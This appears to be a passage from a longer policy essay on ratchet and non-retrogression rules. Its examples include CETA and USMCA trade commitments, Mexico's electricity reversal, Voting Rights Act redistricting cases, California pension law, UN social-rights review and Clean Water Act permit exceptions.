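Timing also matters when a gain in one place is supposed to justify a loss in another. If the new habitat must be working before the old one is destroyed, a court can check the gain instead of relying on a forecast, and a failed attempt wastes money without harming wildlife. Waiting for the new habitat would delay some building, and the Act requires it only where a plan's own schedule does. It is also impossible for habitats that take centuries to form, which are the habitats for which a ban on any loss is easiest to defend.

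## How much policy space do trade ratchets take away?

A government may want to close a market again because opening it failed or because voters have changed their minds. Critics of trade ratchets say that treaties now prevent this for water, health care and other public services. EU institutions reply that negotiators exempted these services. The text of CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, supports part of each claim. But a treaty's text doesn't show what happens when a government reverses an opening anyway, as Mexico has done in its electricity sector since 2021.

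### Open unless listed

CETA opens every sector to the other side's investors unless a government has listed an exception or the treaty excludes the sector. In open sectors, the investment chapter in the Government of Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* bars a government from treating the other side's investors worse than its own, a rule known as national treatment. The market access rule also bars it from capping foreign shareholdings, limiting the number of firms in a market or creating a monopoly, even if the limit applies equally to domestic firms.

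Exceptions take two forms. A government can list an existing restriction, which it may then keep but not tighten, and the ratchet locks in any loosening. It can also reserve a whole sector or activity, which leaves it free to adopt new restrictions there, however open the sector has been in the meantime.

Puccio, Schöllmann and Sabbati (2017), in *CETA and public services*, an analysis for the European Parliament, write that reserved sectors are under a standstill, though they accept in a footnote that governments can introduce stricter measures there. The standstill claim seems to be a mistake, because the treaty exempts any measure that a government "adopts or maintains" in a reserved sector.

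The ratchet thus applies to listed restrictions and to the existing restrictions of local governments, which CETA exempts without listing. If a sector is neither reserved nor covered by a listed restriction, the ratchet has no effect there, because the government gave up all such restrictions when it accepted the treaty. Many ordinary rules are unaffected. For example, a country can tighten hygiene standards for all hospitals, or limit the number of mining concessions to protect nature, without breaching the market access rule.

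### When the next council wants its monopoly back

Sinclair (2019) makes the critics' case in *Trade Treaties, Privatization, & Austerity*, written for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank. Sinclair concedes that trade agreements rarely force governments to privatise anything, but argues that they lock in privatisation once it has happened. Suppose a city opens its waste collection to private firms, the service gets worse, and the next council wants a public monopoly again. The market access rule forbids monopolies. The old one was exempt as an existing restriction, but the city lost that exemption when it let competitors in. Sinclair considers waste management, wastewater and private health insurance especially vulnerable, because governments commonly protect them only by listing existing restrictions.

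The Transnational Institute and six partner organisations warned in *Public Services under Attack* (2015) that ratchets could threaten the return of water services to public control in countries such as France and Germany. They added that reversing privatisation in Britain's National Health Service might count as a breach. They also objected that governments commit services that do not exist yet, since any service they do not list as an exception is open. The Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition, treats ratchet and standstill clauses as a problem of "future proofing" in its *Written Evidence to the International Trade Committee's Inquiry on Trade in Services*. In a legal opinion published by a Canadian public-sector union, Shrybman warned that the ratchet would restrict new initiatives by local bodies, from school boards to municipal utilities.

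Sinclair also notes that the exceptions a country lists often reflect the ideology of the party in power during negotiations. A government can therefore bind its successors by neglecting to reserve sectors as well as by opening markets.

### What the EU kept back

CETA has a general exemption for services supplied "in the exercise of governmental authority", but only if they are neither commercial nor in competition with other suppliers. Puccio and colleagues report that this is usually read narrowly, as covering services such as the police and the courts. The critics largely agree, so the dispute is about the reserved sectors.

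The EU reserved a good deal of policy space. Its list, also in the Government of Canada's text, allows public monopolies in anything that a member state considers a public utility, nationally or locally. The list mentions environmental services among these utilities, so an EU city could probably restore its monopoly on waste collection. It also allows almost any restriction on investment in water supply, so the final text does not support the fear that the ratchet would keep water in private hands. The same freedom applies to health, education and social services that receive public money "in any form".

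The EU's reservations have gaps, however. The one for utilities excludes telecommunications and computer services. The EU-wide one for health leaves out privately funded hospitals, ambulances and residential care, although several member states added their own. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Making Sense of the CETA*, only Germany took a broad reservation for health and social services that covers all five of the treaty's main obligations to investors. The EU's reservations also do not protect Canadian cities.

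The utilities reservation covers market access but not national treatment. An EU country could therefore use it to shut every private firm out of a utility, but would need a further reservation to let Canadian firms stay on worse terms than domestic ones. According to Puccio and colleagues, nine of the 28 countries then in the EU had reserved the right to take any measure in some part of the energy sector, such as electricity generation or the transport of nuclear material.

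The table applies the treaty to four steps that an EU government might want to take.

| Step | Does the ratchet forbid it? | Does anything else in CETA matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Take water supply back from a private company | No, the EU reserved water | The government must compensate a Canadian owner if it expropriates the company |
| Restore a listed cap on foreign ownership after loosening it | Yes | The cap breaches the market access rule once it loses its exemption |
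| Create a mobile phone monopoly in a country with no reservation of its own | No | The market access rule forbids it from the start |
| Tighten safety rules for all hospitals | No | Usually not, if the rules don't discriminate |

The ownership cap is the only clear case of the ratchet removing policy space. The ban on a mobile phone monopoly may matter more to a future government, but the treaty would include it even without the ratchet.

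### The price of taking a company back

Sinclair and TNI both regard claims by foreign investors as the greatest danger to public services. Sinclair cites claims against Argentina for reversing water privatisation and against Slovakia and Poland for reversing private health insurance. Reserving a sector does not protect a government from a claim for expropriation. Under CETA, a government that nationalises a company must pay its market value, measured just before the expropriation or just before news of it became public.

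A treaty can contain this duty without any ratchet, as many older investment treaties do. Puccio and colleagues also point out that national law in the EU and Canada generally requires compensation for expropriation anyway. The payment is not a pure loss, because the city gets a company in return. But the market value of a water company depends on its expected profits. If those profits are high because the company overcharges its customers, the city has to pay a higher price to take it over and stop the overcharging.

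CETA does not let investors bring claims over market access. If a city restored a monopoly in breach of the ratchet, only Canada could challenge that breach. A Canadian waste company would need another ground for a claim, such as expropriation, manifestly arbitrary treatment or discrimination against its existing business. Under the treaty, a change in the law is also not a breach merely because it reduces an investor's profits. When the EU and Canada began applying most of CETA in 2017, they left out the tribunal that would hear investors' claims.

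Defenders of ratchets also argue that investors charge more if they can't rely on the commitment, as with solar subsidies. This matters most for projects that take decades to pay for themselves. *La reforma energética de 2024 enfrentará un escrutinio constante* (Gante, 2026) reports that energy projects in Mexico may need up to 30 years to recover their costs.

### Mexico closes a market it had opened

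In 2013 Mexico changed its constitution to let private companies compete with the state power company, the Federal Electricity Commission (CFE), in generating electricity. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA, took effect in July 2020. In 2021 Mexico, under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, amended its electricity law to favour the CFE.

The United States and Canada requested formal consultations in July 2022. Grunstein and Payan (2022), in *What's up with the USMCA and Mexico's Energy Policy?*, summarise the four American complaints:

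- The law made the grid operator give the CFE's electricity priority over that of its competitors.
- Officials delayed, refused or revoked private companies' permits.
- Only Pemex, the state oil company, got extra time to meet a requirement to supply low-sulphur diesel.
- Companies that bought natural gas from the CFE or Pemex got priority in using the pipelines.

The agreement gave the governments 75 days to settle the matter. After that, the United States and Canada could have asked for a panel, which might have taken about 300 more days. If Mexico had lost and refused to comply, the two countries could have imposed tariffs on its exports. They never asked for a panel. In 2025 Mexico went further and passed a law that gives the CFE at least 54 per cent of electricity generation.

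### What the ratchet had to do with it

The four complaints were about unequal treatment, and the United States could have made them under a treaty with no ratchet. A government that promises not to favour its own companies breaks that promise by sending their electricity to the grid first, whatever its law used to be.

A ratchet would have mattered only if Mexico had claimed an exemption for its electricity law as an existing restriction. A panel would then have had to decide whether the 2021 amendment made the law more restrictive than it was immediately before. But a standstill dated July 2020 would have led to the same answer, because Mexico had opened the sector years before the treaty took effect and only tightened the rules afterwards, so there was no later opening for a ratchet to lock in.

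Mexico's 2025 law leaves private companies, foreign or Mexican, at most 46 per cent of electricity generation. A foreign company would have a stronger claim of unequal treatment if a panel compared it with the CFE, the state utility, than if the panel compared it with private Mexican companies. A market access rule like CETA's might be a more direct obstacle, because it bans some quotas on output even if they treat everyone alike. No panel has ruled on Mexico's law, so it isn't clear how much of the policy the treaty forbids.

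Mexico is therefore weak evidence about ratchets in particular, but better evidence about how far trade commitments of any kind restrain a government determined to return to earlier policies.

### Legal limits and real ones

Mexico had more policy space than its treaty partners thought the agreement allowed. López Obrador kept the policy despite visits from senior American officials and meetings between the government and at least 17 affected companies. Grunstein and Payan suggest that he did not see the outcome as his problem, because his term would end in September 2024 and the next government would face any penalties. The slow procedure weakened the deterrent, since the politicians who broke the rule could expect to leave office before anyone enforced it.

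The dispute may still have hurt Mexico. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA for another 16 years. The two countries had held a round of talks on agriculture and energy in June (González 2026, *EU y México debatirán sobre agricultura y energía*). *México enfrenta la revisión del T-MEC con la protección a inversionistas* (Tapia 2026) reports that their differences over energy could lead them to reopen the treaty's guarantees for foreign investors.

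But we can't attribute the American refusal to electricity. The two governments were also arguing about US tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars. Xinhua's *Mexico working on trade talks ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum said in October that the two governments had resolved many of the issues Washington considers trade barriers, without Mexico surrendering sovereignty. By December Mexico was seeking a separate deal on the tariffs, according to El Financiero's *¿Un acuerdo sin Canadá?* (2026). El Financiero's *Sheinbaum y Trump firmarían acuerdo provisional en cumbre del T-MEC* (2026) reports that the two presidents were expected to sign a provisional version at the G20 summit. A country that needs lower tariffs on its cars may give way on electricity even if no panel finds a breach.

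The need for private investment also limits policy space. Gante writes that Mexico's 2024 energy reform was meant to attract private capital. Even if a government has the legal right to favour its state company, private investors may not want to build the other 46 per cent of electricity generation.

The American refusal did not release Mexico from its obligations. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* explains that the agreement stays fully in force until 1 July 2036. The clause on its duration, quoted in *Trump Administration Decides Not To Extend USMCA for Another Term* (2026), ends the treaty after 16 years unless all three countries confirm that they want to continue. Until then, they will review it every year. Mexico is therefore still bound by its commitments, while investors have lost some of the certainty that was supposed to justify them. Investors in a power plant that opens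 in 2028 and takes 30 years to pay for itself need acceptable rules until 2058, 22 years after the treaty is due to end.

Trade commitments may still limit policy elsewhere, despite Mexico's defiance. A smaller country might have backed down at the first threat of tariffs. Other governments try to comply before anyone complains. Sinclair notes that central agencies in Canada and the United States routinely check proposed regulations against trade and investment commitments. If officials drop a proposal at that stage, researchers have no dispute to count. The governments that take their obligations most seriously may therefore lose the most policy space, and their losses may be the hardest to detect.

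### Promising less than they practise

Governments usually promise less openness than they practise, which suggests that they value policy space. Morita-Jaeger and Winters (2018), in *The UK's future services trade deals with non-EU countries*, give the example of a country that lets foreigners own 100 per cent of a broadcaster. It might promise nothing about broadcasting at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and guarantee only 50 per cent in a trade agreement. It could then lower the limit for investors from its partner countries to as little as 50 per cent without breaking a promise.

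Trade economists call this gap "water". An OECD study of 40 countries found a large gap between their WTO commitments on services and their actual policies. In broadcasting, film, rail and several other sectors, most of the gap came from countries that had made no commitments in those sectors. Later trade agreements have narrowed the gap but very rarely closed it, and they seldom make a country more open than it already was.

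Morita-Jaeger and Winters attribute this gap to a preference for flexibility. Regulators are there to prevent market failures, so they resist promises that might stop them from responding to one. Part of the gap may also reflect stalled negotiations, since many WTO commitments date from the 1990s and markets have opened since then. But governments could have closed it in the WTO's Doha Round, which began in 2001, and their offers made almost no difference. Some may have been saving concessions to trade for something else. The gap is good evidence that governments want to keep the option of going back, but it does not show how often they would use it.

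A ratchet removes this buffer. Suppose the country in the example joins a treaty like CETA. It can't list a 50 per cent cap as an existing restriction, because it has no such cap. If it lists nothing, it has to allow 100 per cent foreign ownership from then on. To stay free to impose a cap later, it has to enter a reservation for broadcasting. Unless negotiators word the reservation narrowly, for example as a right to cap foreign ownership at 50 per cent, investors then have no guarantee, which is worse for them than the old promise of 50 per cent.

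Strict ratchets do not seem, on the whole, to have led governments to promise less. Treaties that open everything except listed exceptions tend to contain more commitments than treaties that list only the open sectors, although the countries that choose them may have been keener on open markets to begin with. Some governments have negotiated exemptions or delays. In the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an agreement among 15 Asian and Pacific countries, the ratchet on investment does not apply to Indonesia, the Philippines, Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar. For the other members, it starts only five years after the agreement took effect.

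Even a full commitment leaves governments some room. By the OECD's measure, about 40 per cent of the restrictiveness of services policy comes from barriers that trade negotiations have traditionally ignored, such as higher taxes on foreign suppliers or a rule that only locally licensed architects may call themselves architects. CETA's rules on national treatment and market access also don't cover subsidies, so a city that can't exclude private competitors may still be able to subsidise its own supplier.

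Investors would gain most from a ratchet in sectors where governments are likely to change course, but governments tend to reserve those sectors. The ratchet then applies mainly to openness that nobody expected governments to reverse, so it probably takes away less policy space than critics fear and gives investors less certainty than supporters hope. The main exception is a change that negotiators did not foresee, such as a new kind of service or the collapse of a market that had looked safe. A later government that wants to reserve such a sector needs its treaty partners' consent, and they can ask for something in return.

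## What if the rule protects the wrong thing?

Ratchets often protect a proxy, such as school spending, because courts need something they can measure. A proxy may serve its purpose when legislators choose it but gradually stop serving that purpose, while the ratchet keeps it in force. This happened in American law on voting rights and public pensions, where courts also tried looser measures.

### Comparing a new map with the old one

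Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied to states and localities, mostly in the South, that Congress suspected of keeping Black citizens from voting. They needed approval from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington before they changed any election rule. Some of them had been passing a new discriminatory law as soon as a court struck down the last one, so Congress required every covered government to prove that its proposed change was harmless.

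The act banned changes that would have the effect of "denying or abridging the right to vote" because of race, but did not say what to compare a new map with. In *Beer v. United States* (1976), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court chose the existing map. The majority held that Section 5 forbade a "retrogression" in minority voters' effective use of the vote.

New Orleans had drawn new districts for its city council. About 45 per cent of residents were Black, but no Black candidate had won a council seat in the 1960s. In the district where Black voters were strongest, the new map raised their share of registered voters from 50.2 to 52.6 per cent. In another, it raised the Black share of the population from 49.4 to 50.6 per cent. The Court's majority approved the map because it expected one or two Black councillors instead of none. Justice White, dissenting, thought the act entitled Black voters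 to a chance at three of the seven seats. The Court did not review the two seats elected by the whole city, because they dated from 1954 and the city had not changed them.

The test thus considered only whether a change made Black voters worse off, however badly off they already were. It put few limits on a city that had always shut them out. In 2000 the Court held that even a deliberately discriminatory change could pass if it did not worsen their position.

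The test's advantage was that officials only had to compare two maps. The lower court in the New Orleans case had instead blocked the city's map because the city could feasibly have drawn a better one. The city held no council elections between 1970 and the Supreme Court's ruling six years later.

### Georgia trades safe seats for influence

In 2001 Georgia's Democrats wanted to keep control of the state senate. Most Black voters supported the party, but the existing map concentrated them in a few districts. The Democrats drew a new map that moved some of these voters into neighbouring districts. The Black share of the voting-age population fell to just over 50 per cent in three districts, one of which had previously been at 60.6 per cent.

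Ten of the eleven Black senators and 33 of the 34 Black representatives voted for the map, which could not have passed without them. John Lewis, a congressman and veteran of the civil rights movement, testified for it. The Justice Department objected, and the court in Washington refused approval because Black voters would be less likely to elect their preferred candidates in the three districts.

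The reference level was questionable. In the early 1990s the Justice Department refused to approve Georgia's maps until the state created more districts with Black majorities. Courts later found that this policy had led to unconstitutional racial gerrymandering. Georgia redrew its senate map in 1997, but it still largely resembled the 1992 map, so a strict ratchet would have preserved some of the policy's results.

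Spreading Black voters across more districts can win or lose them seats, depending on how many white voters support their preferred candidates. Suppose three districts are 60 per cent Black and a fourth is 20 per cent Black. Black voters' preferred candidates have a 95 per cent chance in each of the first three and no chance in the fourth, so they would win 2.85 seats on average. Making all four districts 50 per cent Black might give those candidates an 80 per cent chance in each, raising the average to 3.2 seats. If white voters hardly ever supported them, the chance might be only 60 per cent, and the average would fall to 2.4. A ratchet on the Black share of each district would forbid the change in both cases.

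All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court (2003) accepted in *Georgia v. Ashcroft* that a state could reduce such large majorities. The four dissenters would have let it rely on "coalition" districts, where minority voters win with help from others, if it proved that the help would reliably come. The other five justices also counted "influence" districts, where minority voters may not be able to elect their preferred candidate but can play a substantial part in the election. They would also consider whether the minority's representatives held powerful posts in the legislature and whether they supported the map. These five sent the case back to the lower court but thought Georgia had probably met its burden.

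The majority argued that political power involves more than winning seats, since a group with fewer representatives of its own may get more of the laws it wants if it has more allies. It cited research finding that the concentrated districts of the early 1990s had made Congress less likely to adopt policies that Black voters supported.

Justice Souter replied for the dissenters that nobody could measure influence. "Would two influence districts offset the loss of one majority-minority district?" he asked, and if not, would three or four? He also doubted that minority voters in such districts always had real influence. In his example, reproduced by FindLaw, minority Democrats make up 20 per cent of a district's voters and other Democrats 51 per cent, so the Democratic candidate can win without a single minority vote. Even a candidate who needs minority votes may be able to ignore those voters'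 interests if the Republican would be worse for them.

In *Thinking about Minority Political Influence*, Grofman (2010) calls the influence standard more comprehensive than the older test but "far harder to operationalize". Bedoya (2006) describes influence districts as an "empty promise" for Hispanic voters, whom the Georgia case did not consider.

The older measure was not perfectly precise either. Georgia counted an increase from 12 to 13 districts with a Black majority under the new map, while the Justice Department counted a decrease from 12 to 11. They disagreed about whether to count people who identified both as Black and as members of another minority. A court can settle that kind of dispute by choosing a definition, but it can't decide that way how much influence makes up for a lost seat.

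The support of Black legislators is good evidence that the map was not a disguised attack on Black voters, but weaker evidence that it would leave those voters better off, because the legislators also wanted to keep their party's majority and the posts that came with it. The lower court had heard expert testimony that voting in the three districts was highly polarised by race, and found that Georgia had not adequately rebutted it. A state with worse motives could use the Supreme Court's test to break up a safe district and claim that Black voters had gained influence elsewhere.

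### Congress restores the measure, and the Court removes the rule

Congress rejected the looser test three years later, when it renewed Section 5 for another 25 years. A supporter said in the House debate that the approval procedure was meant to protect minority citizens' ability to elect their preferred candidates (Congressional Record, 2006). Congress also banned changes with a discriminatory purpose, even if they made nothing worse.

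*Senate Report 109-295* states that the amendment overrides *Ashcroft* only "in part" and protects "naturally occurring" districts with a clear majority of minority voters. The U.S. Senate committee did not want the amendment to require states to create influence or coalition districts. It thus preferred a measure that courts could apply, at the risk of protecting one form of political power better than others.

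Section 5 relied on a second proxy, which Congress left unchanged. The formula that decided which places needed approval used literacy tests and low voter turnout in the 1960s and early 1970s as signs of where discrimination was likely. By 2006 it was hard to tell how well these signs still predicted discrimination. The Senate report counted 39 cases since 1982 in which courts had found that a covered place had broken the act's nationwide ban on voting discrimination, and 40 such cases elsewhere. But the covered places held less than 39 per cent of the population, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 109-478*, so on these figures they had at least one and a half times as many violations per head as other places.

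The approval procedure may also have made it hard to tell whether it was still needed. In 2005 the Justice Department objected to one of 4,734 proposed changes, compared with 66 of 2,848 in 1982. The drop could mean that the rule was deterring discrimination, or that hardly anyone would have attempted it anyway.

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula as out of date. It left Section 5 in place, but without a formula the section applies to almost nobody, and Congress has not passed a new one. A dispute about an outdated list of places ended the ban on backsliding in all of them, much as Doremus feared for rigid environmental laws.

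Minority voters could still sue under Section 2, the nationwide ban, but they had to prove their case while the contested rule stayed in force. In April 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* significantly narrowed the circumstances in which voters can use Section 2 to challenge a map for diluting their votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). Karlan (2026) argues in *Bang, Bang, Bang* that the ruling kills off the Voting Rights Act.

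### Pensions for work not yet done

California's courts have created a ratchet that protects public employees' pensions. Monahan (2012), in *Statutes as Contracts*, traces how they came to treat pension laws as contracts between the state and its employees. Monahan explains that courts in many states forbid any harmful change to current employees' benefits, even for work not yet done. An employee hired in 2005 can therefore keep earning a pension on the 2005 terms until retirement. If the legislature improves the terms in 2010, the employee can keep the improvement too.

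Under the traditional version of the rule, a government that reduces a benefit must offer a comparable new advantage in return. *Overprotecting Public Employee Pensions*, a paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, objects that a state with this rule can't reduce cost-of-living increases or make employees contribute more.

The rule protects only one part of public employees' pay, because the state can still cut their salaries or dismiss them. A city that can't slow the growth of pensions may freeze wages or lay people off, which can hurt the same employees more than slower pension growth would. If the purpose is to give public employees a secure income, protecting the pension formula only partly achieves it.

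The employees' best argument is that they have relied on the promise. In 1945 the city of Long Beach abolished its pensions about a month before a firefighter named Kern would have completed the 20 years of service he needed. Two years later the state supreme court ruled for Kern, in one of the decisions that led to the rule. Without some protection, a government could receive decades of work from an employee and cancel the pension just before it was due.

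Employees also rely on the pension they expect to earn from future work, because many pensions grow most in the last years of a career. Suppose an employee earns 2 per cent of final salary for each year of service. After 20 years, on a salary of $50,000, their pension is $20,000 a year. If they stay for another ten years and their salary rises to $80,000, it will be $48,000, so the last ten years add more than the first 20 did. Someone who accepted low pay early on to earn that larger pension would lose a lot if the state changed the terms halfway.

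A narrower rule could protect most of this. The state might keep the 2 per cent rate for the first 20 years, still based on final salary, but pay only 1.5 per cent for each later year. The employee would then get $44,000 instead of $48,000. Employees' reliance is a strong argument against wiping out the value of past service, but a much weaker one against a moderate cut in what they earn from future service.

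### The savings fall on newcomers

A government that can't reduce current employees' pensions has to find the savings elsewhere, and future employees have no contract to enforce. California's Public Employees' Pension Reform Act, which took effect in 2013, cut new employees' pensions the most and left most existing terms in place for everyone else.

This makes the cuts slow and deep. For example, a city with 1,000 employees, each earning pension rights worth $20,000 a year, could save $2 million a year by reducing everyone's new pension rights by 10 per cent. If it may cut only the pensions of new employees and replaces 50 people a year, it can't save $2 million in the first year even if it gives them no pension. After four years it will have 200 new employees, if none has left, and can reach the target by cutting their pensions in half.

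Newcomers at least know the terms when they take the job. If the pension is too poor, they can work elsewhere, and the city may have to raise wages to attract them, which passes some of the cost back to taxpayers. But they have no say when the legislature and the unions negotiate the reform, and they do the same work as their colleagues for a smaller pension. The rule may not be the only cause of this gap, because current employees vote and belong to unions, and a legislature might spare them even if it were free to cut their pensions.

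### When the formula protects a loophole

Some employees could raise their pensions by inflating their pay just before they retired, a practice known as pension spiking. If a pension is 60 per cent of final pay, an employee who cashes in $20,000 of unused leave in the last year can gain $12,000 a year for life. The 2013 reform closed such loopholes for current employees too, and unions sued. The rule, read strictly, required the state to compensate employees for losing a benefit that the pension system was never meant to provide.

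In 2016 a state appeals court upheld the change because employees would still have a "reasonable" pension. *The Fate of Public Employee Pensions*, a comment in the *California Law Review*, objects that this approach would threaten public pensions in general. The objection resembles Souter's point about influence. If a pension of 60 per cent of salary is reasonable, a court may find it hard to explain why 55 per cent is not, and a legislature could cut pensions again every few years.

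The state supreme court chose a narrower solution in July 2020. It unanimously upheld the reform in *Alameda County Deputy Sheriff's Assn. v. Alameda County Employees' Retirement Assn*, in an opinion by Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2020). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2020) explains that the state owed employees no comparable advantage, because providing one would have allowed the abuse to continue. The court also left room for future changes needed to address proven threats to a pension system's survival. But it kept the rule for other cuts to current employees' pensions, according to Nossaman's *The California Supreme Court Addresses the California Rule* (2020). The decision therefore removed a loophole but did little for newcomers.

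### A precise measure or a broad one

The two cases differ in who could defend the measure and who could change it.

| | Voting maps | California pensions |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | Minority voters' position under the existing map | Current employees' pension terms, including for future work |
| What the measure can miss | Power gained through allies or in other districts | Wages, job security and the pensions of newcomers |
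| Who could object to a change | The Justice Department, with minority voters able to join the case | Current employees and their unions |
| How the measure was corrected | Congress overrode the influence test | The state supreme court let the legislature close loopholes |
| How long it took | Three years from the *Ashcroft* ruling | Seven and a half years from the start of the reform |

Congress could act quickly because the dispute was over the meaning of a statute, which it could rewrite. California's legislature can't do the same, because the pension rule rests on the constitutional protection of contracts. It had to pass a reform, wait for someone to sue and hope that the judges would change their reading. A proxy is therefore riskier in a constitution than in a statute, particularly if the facts behind it are likely to change.

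Precise measures are easier to enforce than broad ones. An employee can compare two pension formulas, and a court can count the voters in a district. But a rule based on that count may keep protecting a group's 60 per cent majority after 50 per cent has become enough to elect its preferred candidate. Similarly, a rule that fixes the number of human officials could remain in force after that number has stopped being a useful sign of human authority. A broad measure such as "influence" or a "reasonable pension" can adapt to new facts, but it also lets a government describe almost any loss as an acceptable trade-off.

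Souter's coalition districts lie between the two. The state could change a district's racial make-up, but only if it proved that minority voters could still elect their preferred candidates. This protects the outcome while letting the proxy, racial make-up, vary. It requires good evidence about how people will vote, which Georgia did not produce, and a court that can judge a forecast. It would be harder to apply to pensions, where employees and taxpayers disagree about which outcome to protect. A state that protects the income people expected when they were hired will reach different answers from one that protects only what they have already earned.

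## Which exceptions and reviews reduce the costs?

Lawmakers have found several ways to allow some rollbacks while still blocking most of them. A government can then fix a bad pension formula or an unattainable river standard without having the power to repeal whatever it likes. These methods suit different problems, so a procedure that corrects a miscalculation may not help a town that wants to try something new.

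### Making the government give reasons

Under a justification test, an outside body judges the government's reasons. In the two-period model, a fairly accurate test did better than both free repeal and an absolute ratchet. The UN committee on social rights has run such a test for decades, with much less success.

The committee introduced the idea in 1990, in a 47-word passage. Warwick breaks it into five questions: whether the measure is a step back, whether the state used all the resources it had, whether it acted deliberately, whether it considered the measure carefully, and whether social rights as a whole justify the measure. General Comment No. 19 later added the factors on alternatives, participation and independent review.

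Some of these questions conflict. Evidence that a government studied a cut carefully counts in its favour on one question, but it also shows that the cut was deliberate, which counts against it on another. The committee has also never settled whether, to break the rule, a government must intend only the measure or also the harm. If it must intend the harm, hardly any government would break the rule. British governments, for example, adopted austerity deliberately, but no public evidence shows that they meant to lower living standards.

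In May 2012, more than four years after the financial crisis began, the committee's chair sent all member states a shorter test. A cut may last only as long as the crisis. It must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm social rights more. It must not discriminate, and the government must do all it can to limit the growth of inequality. It must protect a minimum core of each right at all times.

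Warwick (2016), in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises*, objects that states already had to avoid discrimination and protect the minimum core. Only two of the letter's conditions are therefore specific to steps back, whereas the older test had about eight factors. The letter does not define a crisis or specify who declares one or when it ends. Its necessity condition is ambiguous. Read literally, it requires a government to choose whichever policy harms social rights least. Warwick thinks the committee more probably meant that a cut must be a necessary response to the crisis, with due regard for rights. The committee would then have to weigh rights against economic benefits, and those benefits could in effect excuse a government from its obligations.

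The requirement that cuts be temporary suits cuts made in a recession, but not the correction of a mistaken policy. A government that finds its housing subsidy mainly raises rents will want to end it permanently. Under the 2012 test, it would have to restore the subsidy once the economy recovered. General Comment No. 19 counts a lasting effect against a cut but does not prohibit the cut on that ground alone. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) also seems to allow permanent corrections. According to its official summary, a setback in climate or environmental policy that harms human rights must be exceptional, necessary, proportionate and justified by objective criteria.

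A test can't guide governments if they don't know what it is. Warwick (2025), in *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights*, counts ten versions of the UN doctrine. In a blog post on the same research, *Finding the Essence of Non-Retrogression* (2025), Warwick writes that some cuts are indefensible, but that in many other cases it is unclear whether the doctrine permits the measure. This confusion helps explain why the committee raised the doctrine only nine times in its country reviews in the five years after the financial crisis.

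The test has worked better in an individual complaint. In 2013 authorities in Madrid sold about 4,800 public flats and other property to investment companies, although the economic crisis had increased the need for housing. A family complained to the committee, which found in 2017 that the sale was an unjustified step back (Casla, Ponce and colleagues, 2025, *Litigation on the Progressive Realisation of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*). Warwick considers this the committee's most rigorous use of the doctrine until then. It was also an easy case, with ample evidence and a complainant who had applied for social housing without success for twelve years.

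### Which steps back are worth reviewing?

Reviews cost money and take officials' time, so requiring one for every small change can waste more than it saves. *Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) addresses this problem with a theory of costly audits.

When audits are cheap enough, the best rule for officials who tend to overspend is a limit with an escape clause, which divides them into three groups. Those with small needs choose their spending freely below the limit. Those with somewhat larger needs have to spend exactly the limit, which is more than some of them need and less than others need. Those with much larger needs can ask for an audit and get the right amount, but an official who asks without a large enough need faces a penalty.

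Auditing officials who need more than the limit allows would be wasteful, even though holding them to it seems unfair. Suppose an audit costs €2 million, and holding such an official to the limit does €1 million of harm. The public is then better off without the audit, even if the official does need more.

In the 2016 working paper, Halac and Yared also prove that a rule should never require audits of everyone, however cheap audits are. If such a rule were changed to let officials skip the audit by accepting the lowest amount that anyone could properly need, those with very small needs would do so. They would spend slightly too little or exactly the right amount, and the public would save the cost of auditing them.

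Letting an official choose an amount below the limit is valuable only if the official's bias is moderate. An official who always wants the largest possible budget will choose the limit whatever the need, so the rule might as well fix the amount. The escape clause is still useful with such an official, because an audit can identify the cases that deserve more.

For environmental or social protection, the limit becomes a minimum. A government could raise or lower protection freely above that minimum, but could go below it only after a review and for a substantial reason. Under the UN test, a government must instead justify any step back from the current level, including a small cut to a generous programme. The committee is then supposed to examine trivial changes as well as serious ones, but more often it examines neither.

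Germany made the escape clause in its borrowing limit harder to abuse by narrowing the wording. Until 2010 the government could exceed the limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could describe almost any recession. The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on public finances. Parliament must approve its use, along with a plan to repay the extra debt. The repayment plan gives the government a reason not to borrow more than it needs.

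### Writing the exceptions into the law

The US Clean Water Act relies on a list of exceptions. Factories and sewage works need permits that limit what they discharge into rivers and lakes, and each permit lasts at most five years. Since 1987, section 402(o) of the act has generally forbidden officials to renew a permit with looser limits. In its guidance on limits based on water quality, EPA, the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the ban as conditional. Officials may loosen such a limit if they follow the act's rules for protecting that body of water, or if one of the listed exceptions applies. The main exceptions are these:

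- The facility has changed substantially since it received the permit.
- New information has appeared that would have justified a looser limit at the time.
- Officials made a technical mistake or misread the law when they set a limit by their own professional judgement.
- Events outside the permit holder's control make a looser limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy.
- The permit holder installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet the limit.

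The exception for new information cleverly excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods, so a new administration can't create "new information" by rewriting its own documents. Officials have to cite a fact about the world instead. The drawback is that a better laboratory method doesn't qualify, even if it is a real discovery.

The exception for equipment that doesn't work as expected lets officials correct overoptimistic forecasts. Suppose they set a limit of 10 milligrams per litre because they expect a new filter to achieve it, but the filter achieves only 14 even when run well. The next permit can then allow 14. The factory must show that it operated and maintained the filter properly, because it might otherwise run the filter badly to get a looser limit. No exception allows a permit that would violate the river's water quality standard or be looser than the national guidelines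 in force at renewal.

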